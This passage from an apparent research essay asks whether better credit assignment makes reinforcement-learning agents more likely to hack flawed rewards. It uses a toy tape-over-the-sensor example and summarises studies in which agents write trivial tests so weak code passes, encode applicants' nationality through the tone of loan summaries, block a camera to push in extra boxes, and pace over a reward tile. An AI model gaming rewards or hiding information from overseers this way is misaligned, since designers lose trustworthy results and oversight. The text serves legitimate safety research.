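The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. The first premise is only partly true, because a flawed reward or goal misgeneralisation can also lead an agent to the coin, and better credit assignment corrects neither.

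The opposite argument, that better credit assignment increases exploitation, also has four premises:

1. Outcome rewards are imperfect.
2. Some exploits need several coordinated steps, and the early steps earn nothing by themselves.
3. Better credit assignment lets the learner connect the early steps with the reward they eventually bring.
4. The agent carries out the exploit often enough during training to learn from it.

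The first premise is hard to dispute. Wang and colleagues point out that even automatic checkers, which many people assume are safe from reward hacking, measure only a narrow part of what designers care about. A checker that scores only final answers gives a valid derivation the same score as a correct guess with invented reasoning.

The fourth premise is more doubtful. Suppose an exploit needs five unusual steps, and the agent takes each one 10% of the time. The agent completes the exploit in one out of 100,000 episodes on average, so a training run of 10,000 episodes has only about a 10% chance of including it at least once. But the chance is higher if the agent can find a cruder version of the exploit first and improve it gradually, as it may.

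### A roll of tape

With one change, the key example can illustrate both arguments. Suppose a sensor reports each time the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 5 for each report. At step 0, the agent can take a roll of tape instead of the key or the coin. Taking the tape earns nothing by itself, but at the door 200 steps later, the agent can stick it over the sensor. The sensor then reports two openings while the door stays shut, so the agent gets a reward of 10 without doing anything the designers wanted.

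| Learner | Preferred item | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only immediate reward | Coin | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate credit, never tries the tape | Key | 5 | 5 |
| Accurate credit, has learned to use the tape | Tape | 10 | 0 |

A learner with accurate credit ends up with a true return of 0 if it discovers the exploit and 5 if it doesn't. If tape had no effect on the sensor, it would end up with 5. The reward is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition whichever learner the designers use, but only a learner that has accurate credit and discovers the exploit hacks it.

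The tape's value depends on what the agent does at the door. If the agent uses the tape there with probability $x$, taking the tape is worth $10x$ on average. Early in training $x$ might be 10%, which makes the tape worth 1, and accurate credit would lead the agent to take it less often. But using the tape at the door brings an immediate reward, so even a short-sighted learner learns to use it if it arrives with the tape often enough. Once $x$ exceeds one half, the tape is worth more than the key, and accurate credit favours taking it. An agent that stops taking the tape before then may never discover that the tape can be worth more.

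Less noisy credit also reduces the amount of experience the learner needs. Suppose the agent always uses the tape when it has it, but takes it in only 1% of episodes. With full returns, the apples give each episode a variance of 200. Key episodes are plentiful, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the tape episodes. For the tape's lead of 5 to be two standard errors, the learner needs

$$n = \frac{4 \times 200}{5^2} = 32$$

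episodes with the tape, or about 3,200 in total. A perfect hindsight baseline would remove the noise from the apples, so a single episode with the tape would be enough, and the agent produces one about every 100 episodes. Noisy credit therefore delays the exploit without preventing it.

### Experiments on capability

In an early set of experiments, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents of varying capability on nine flawed rewards in four environments, including a traffic simulator and a model of blood glucose control. The experiments mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, but also training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

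More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Stopping it kept the other cars moving fast but left its passengers stuck.

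Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In the video game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks generally flew better and did well on both rewards.

These results make the second argument more plausible but don't test it. A larger network may predict distant rewards better, but it can also represent more complicated behaviour, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

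### Removing credit between steps

A more direct test keeps the flawed reward fixed and changes only how far back credit is assigned. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) did this in *MONA* while testing a safeguard against what they call multi-step reward hacking. A hack is multi-step if its high return requires at least two steps together, such as taking the tape and using it.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent gets credit for an action only from its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval reward $r^A$:

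$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

An overseer sets the approval by judging how useful the action will be later, without observing what it leads to. The agent maximises this sum one step at a time, as if $\gamma$ were 0, so all the foresight in its training signal comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with an ordinary reinforcement learner that used the same rewards but, unlike MONA, passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

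In the first MONA environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. This result held across ten runs of each method.

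Suppose trivial and thorough tests both earn 0.1 for validity, and the code then earns 0.95 on trivial tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary learning gives the test-writing step a total of 1.05 for trivial tests and 0.7 for thorough ones, while MONA gives it 0.1 in both cases. MONA therefore removes the incentive to write trivial tests, but it doesn't teach the model to write thorough ones, so the model's existing behavior stays largely in place.

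In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model received 1 if its decision matched the rewarded one and −1 if it didn't, so the highest possible average without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

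The ordinary agent scored higher than this with almost no penalties. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for one nationality than for the other. When the researchers switched only the nationality in an application, the agent's reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the switch made no difference.

The penalty may have contributed little to this. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality only through the tone of its summaries. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

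The loan experiment also shows how an agent can build up a coordinated exploit gradually, without having to find the whole exploit at once by chance. Early in training, the ordinary agent's summaries worked well even when an untrained copy of the model made the decision, because that copy already responded to their tone. Later, the agent got better at decoding its own summaries, while the untrained copy did worse with them.

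The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, though the designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. An agent that looked many steps ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent, given approval based on a policy that solved the task as intended, pushed in a single box.

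Farquhar and colleagues also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one. MONA's protection therefore didn't depend on the agent failing to discover the exploit. Results from the three environments support the claim that passing credit between steps can teach an agent to exploit a flawed reward. But the language-model episodes had only two steps, so the evidence about longer delays comes from small grids.

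### When the approval depends on the outcome

MONA's protection can disappear if the approval depends on what happens after the action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the frozen model to make the rewarded decision.

This matters because many credit-assignment methods compute step rewards from outcomes. VinePPO scores a step by sampling continuations, much as the failed version of MONA did. Under an optimal reward redistribution, an agent that maximises only its immediate reward still acts as if it were maximising reward over the full horizon, so setting $\gamma$ to 0 would not stop it from taking the tape.

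Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for an overseer to approve an agent's actions, from independent judgement to full dependence on outcomes. At the safest end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them complete the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent. At the other end, the overseer observes the real outcome and calculates approval from it, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

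### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can miss good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first opinion would have discouraged it.

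The agent can still do better than the overseer. If the optimisation is perfect and the approval for each action equals the return an expert could expect to earn after it, MONA produces a policy at least as good as the expert's. That return is calculated from the given reward, so this doesn't guarantee that the policy does what the designers want. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it mainly for future systems whose plans people might not understand.

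MONA also does not prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. An agent can also try to persuade the overseer that a bad action is promising. And if it accidentally reaches a state where one more step would exploit the reward, it still has an incentive to take that step.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that ordinary PPO exploited the reward in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from data that the original researchers released, so they aren't an independent replication of the training.

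Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two learned classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting exploitation, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval reward. In the best run, the agent never exploited the reward, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with around a million in the original training, and most settings were run only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything may not have learned to exploit the reward yet. A classifier that predicts exploitation also needs examples of it, so this approach loses part of the appeal of MONA, which is meant to work even when the overseer can't recognise the exploit.

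### Language models in the gridworlds

Improving credit assignment gave a less informative result in another set of experiments. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text games for language models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on an observed reward. Some environments also have a hidden reward that measures what the designers want.

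In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it receives the observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile. At both 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 22 and the hidden reward about 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. The 14-billion-parameter run ended before training converged.

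Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models found the back-and-forth strategy immediately and never sampled complete laps. They also blame GRPO's uniform credit, because an agent that completes most of a lap gets about the same total as one that exploits the tile from the start. But finer credit might not have helped much. A larger model that completed laps without any training on the task scored 48 on the hidden reward but only 24 on the observed one, 2 points more than the exploit. Even perfect credit assignment would therefore favor laps only slightly.

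To test finer credit assignment, they replaced GRPO with GiGPO, which adds step-level credit. They report this comparison for two other environments, Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation, but not for Boat Race. GiGPO made no difference in either environment. They attribute this to the models never trying the safe or optimal path, which left GiGPO nothing to credit.

This explanation fits Island Navigation well. The smaller models mistook water for the goal and walked into it, which ended the episode and avoided the penalty of −1 for each further step. An agent that never reaches the real goal can't learn that reaching it gives more reward. But the observed and hidden rewards are the same in this environment, so results there don't show what happens when the reward is flawed.

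Absent Supervisor does have a flawed reward. The shorter path to the goal crosses a tile that the agent should avoid, but the observed reward penalizes this only when a supervisor is present. If the agent tried the safe path while the supervisor was absent, it would find that the longer route earns less, so a lack of exploration can't be the whole explanation for its behavior. A prompt that encouraged exploration made the agent try more alternatives at first, but it adopted the shortcut once it had found it. Better credit assignment would confirm the agent's preference for the shortcut.

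GiGPO changed nothing in Absent Supervisor, but that is weak evidence about either argument. The first doesn't apply because the reward is flawed. According to the second, better credit assignment increases exploitation when an exploit is hard to learn, and GRPO had already learned this one.

The models learned to exploit the flawed reward, but training on it also improved the hidden reward, which measures performance by the designers' standard. In Absent Supervisor, the hidden reward rose from −56 to about 10 in two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, and from −62.5 to about 25 with the 14-billion-parameter one. The observed reward ended about 15 points higher than the hidden one in both cases. In Boat Race, the hidden reward rose from between −29 and −23 to about 0.

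### Is a short horizon a good safeguard?

Limiting the horizon prevents the agent from learning exploits that take a long time to produce reward, but it also rules out good plans that take equally long. In Camera Dropbox, some intermediate horizons were long enough for the agent to push in one box but too short for it to learn to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the task so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could look further ahead without learning the exploit. A suitable horizon exists in these cases because the exploit takes longer than the intended solution.

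No such horizon exists in the tape example, because the key and the tape both give their reward after 200 steps. A learner that ignores rewards more than 100 steps away takes the coin, which gives its reward sooner. A learner that counts rewards 200 steps away takes the tape once it has discovered how to use it.

Discounting can have the even worse result of ruling out the intended behaviour while keeping the exploit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted values at step 0 are 1 for the coin, 0.67 for the key and 1.34 for the tape, so the agent prefers the tape to the coin and the coin to the key. This can happen whenever an exploit yields more reward than the intended behaviour after a similar delay. A fixed cutoff before the door avoids the problem because it gives both delayed rewards a weight of zero.

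With MONA, the overseer's approval can replace the later rewards that the short horizon excludes. If the overseer expects the key to earn 5 and sees no use for the tape, the key's total is 5, the coin's is 1 and the tape's is 0, so the agent takes the key. If the overseer doesn't know what the key is for, the agent takes the coin. If the overseer approves whatever led to high observed returns in the past, the tape's total is 10, so the agent takes the tape.

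Without a capable overseer, the choice depends on how likely and how harmful the exploit is. Let $p$ be the probability that training with a full horizon ends in the exploit. The average true return is then $5(1-p)$, compared with 1 for the short-sighted agent, so the full horizon is better if $p$ is below 80%. If the exploit also did damage that reduced the true return to −20, the average would be $5(1-p) - 20p$, and the full horizon would be better only if $p$ were below 16%. Designers may find $p$ hard to estimate, especially for exploits they wouldn't recognise.
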